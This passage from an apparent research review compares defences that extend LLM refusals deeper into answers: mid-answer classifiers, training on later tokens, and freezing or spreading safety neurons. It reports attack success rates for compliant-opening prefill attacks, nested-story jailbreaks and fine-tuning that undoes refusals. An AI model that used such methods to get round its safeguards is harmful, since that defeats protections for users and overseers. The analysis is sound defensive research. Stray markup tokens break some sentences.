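The classifier also worked on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which needed only fine-tuning. On AdvBench, the success rate of attacks that supply a compliant opening fell from 92.1% to 0.4%. Attacks using nested stories still succeeded 10% of the time. Re-evaluating often at first and less often later worked about as well as re-evaluating at every step, and added fewer than 0.2 tokens per token generated.

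The evidence on utility is much weaker. Li and Kim report that Mistral's GSM8K score rose from 41.1% to 41.8% and its MMLU score fell from 59.1% to 58.2%. The new scores are identical to those in an appendix for the model without the special token. Without that token, their Llama-2 model was no safer against direct requests than one with ordinary fine-tuning. Li and Kim therefore seem to have measured safety with the classifier on and these two abilities with it off. They did not evaluate how helpful the Llama-2 model was.

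They also give no over-refusal rate, although they acknowledge that a classifier that interrupts more readily will cut off more harmless answers. Against nested stories, interrupting Llama-2 after one verdict of "malicious" gave an attack success rate of 2%, the same as in their main results. Waiting for three such verdicts in a row raised the rate to 6%, and waiting for five raised it to 14%. To choose between these settings, a developer would need to know how many harmless answers each one interrupts.

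Ordinary models may already have the information they need to refuse partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the marker that opens the assistant's turn carries a strong safety signal, and that reinserting the marker can trigger this signal at any point in the answer. If so, models fail to refuse late in an answer partly because this information goes unused.

### Training the later tokens

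Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, AAAI 2026) try to change the model's predictions later in the answer without adding a classifier. They argue that training sends a strong signal to the first tokens of an answer and a weaker one to later tokens, so the model's predictions for later tokens stay close to those of the pretrained model. They define a measure of this signal but publish no measurements of it. A simpler explanation is that pretrained models already continue a refusal well once it has begun, which leaves safety training little to correct in later tokens.

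Bach and colleagues look for what they call incomplete learning by finding "base-favoured" tokens, to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the aligned one does. These are mostly punctuation and formatting. Such tokens must exist whenever the two models differ, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. On harmful requests, they counted about 45 near the start of the answer and 35 later, so the count doesn't show that the later positions in particular are undertrained.

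Their training method doesn't depend on that interpretation. It lowers the scores of the 100 most base-favoured tokens at each position in harmful answers, and also trains the model to imitate a teacher with the scores

$$z_{\text{teacher}}=1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}}-0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

where z is the score from which a model calculates a token's probability. If the aligned model gives a token 3 and the pretrained model gives it 5, the teacher gives it 2.6. If the scores are the other way round, the teacher gives it 5.4. The teacher thus exaggerates whatever alignment changed, at every position.

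The table gives the share of harmful AdvBench requests that succeeded before and after this training. For the last column, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of each model on Dolly with LoRA before testing them.

| Model | Compliant opening supplied | Direct request after fine-tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
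| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

No score on five ability tests fell by more than 1.2 points, but Bach and colleagues did not test over-refusal. They compared their method with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples only on Llama-2, where the recovery examples did almost as well, with 0.8% when the opening was supplied and the same 4.4% after fine-tuning. The simpler method might therefore be enough, at least for that model.

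### Whether spreading safety conflicts with freezing it

Freezing preserves a model's existing safety mechanism, while the other methods aim to make the model less dependent on it. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) argues against defences that preserve or strengthen the dominant refusal neurons, because someone with access to the weights can still find them. Its method switches off those neurons during training and drops others at random, so that refusals don't come to depend on another small group.

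This objection is about deliberate editing, but Li and Kim freeze neurons to limit accidental damage while a developer adapts a model. Freezing doesn't stop anyone from editing the model later, and it doesn't make the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

Spreading safety might not prevent accidental damage either. Removing one neuron or direction leaves the other safety mechanisms intact, but fine-tuning can change the whole model and might weaken every mechanism at once. Suppose a model has three mechanisms, any one of which is enough for a refusal, and each fails on 10% of harmful requests. All three fail on only 0.1% of requests if the failures are independent, but on 10% if they always coincide. Neither Coalson and Hong nor Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report fine-tuning their finished models on harmless data to test this. Bach and colleagues did run that test, with good results, but they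 had spread safety over more of the answer, not over more neurons.

Deliberate retraining is a further threat, which Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do not try to stop. Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama-2's refusals by retraining it on only 100 harmful examples. An open-weight model that still refuses harmful requests after losing its safety neurons could be just as easy to retrain to comply with them.

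Addition by Subtraction combines the two approaches to some extent, because it freezes the original safety neurons while other neurons learn to refuse. A developer could go further by spreading safety first, then freezing both the old and the new safety neurons before adapting the model to a task. The frozen set would be larger, but Li and Kim's results suggest that the model could still learn the task, since Llama-2 reached a low training loss with about 72% of its neurons frozen. Finding the new neurons could be harder. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko judge their method a success partly because detection methods no longer find a small set of neurons that refusals depend on, and a developer who wants to freeze such a set would have the same difficulty finding it as an attacker.
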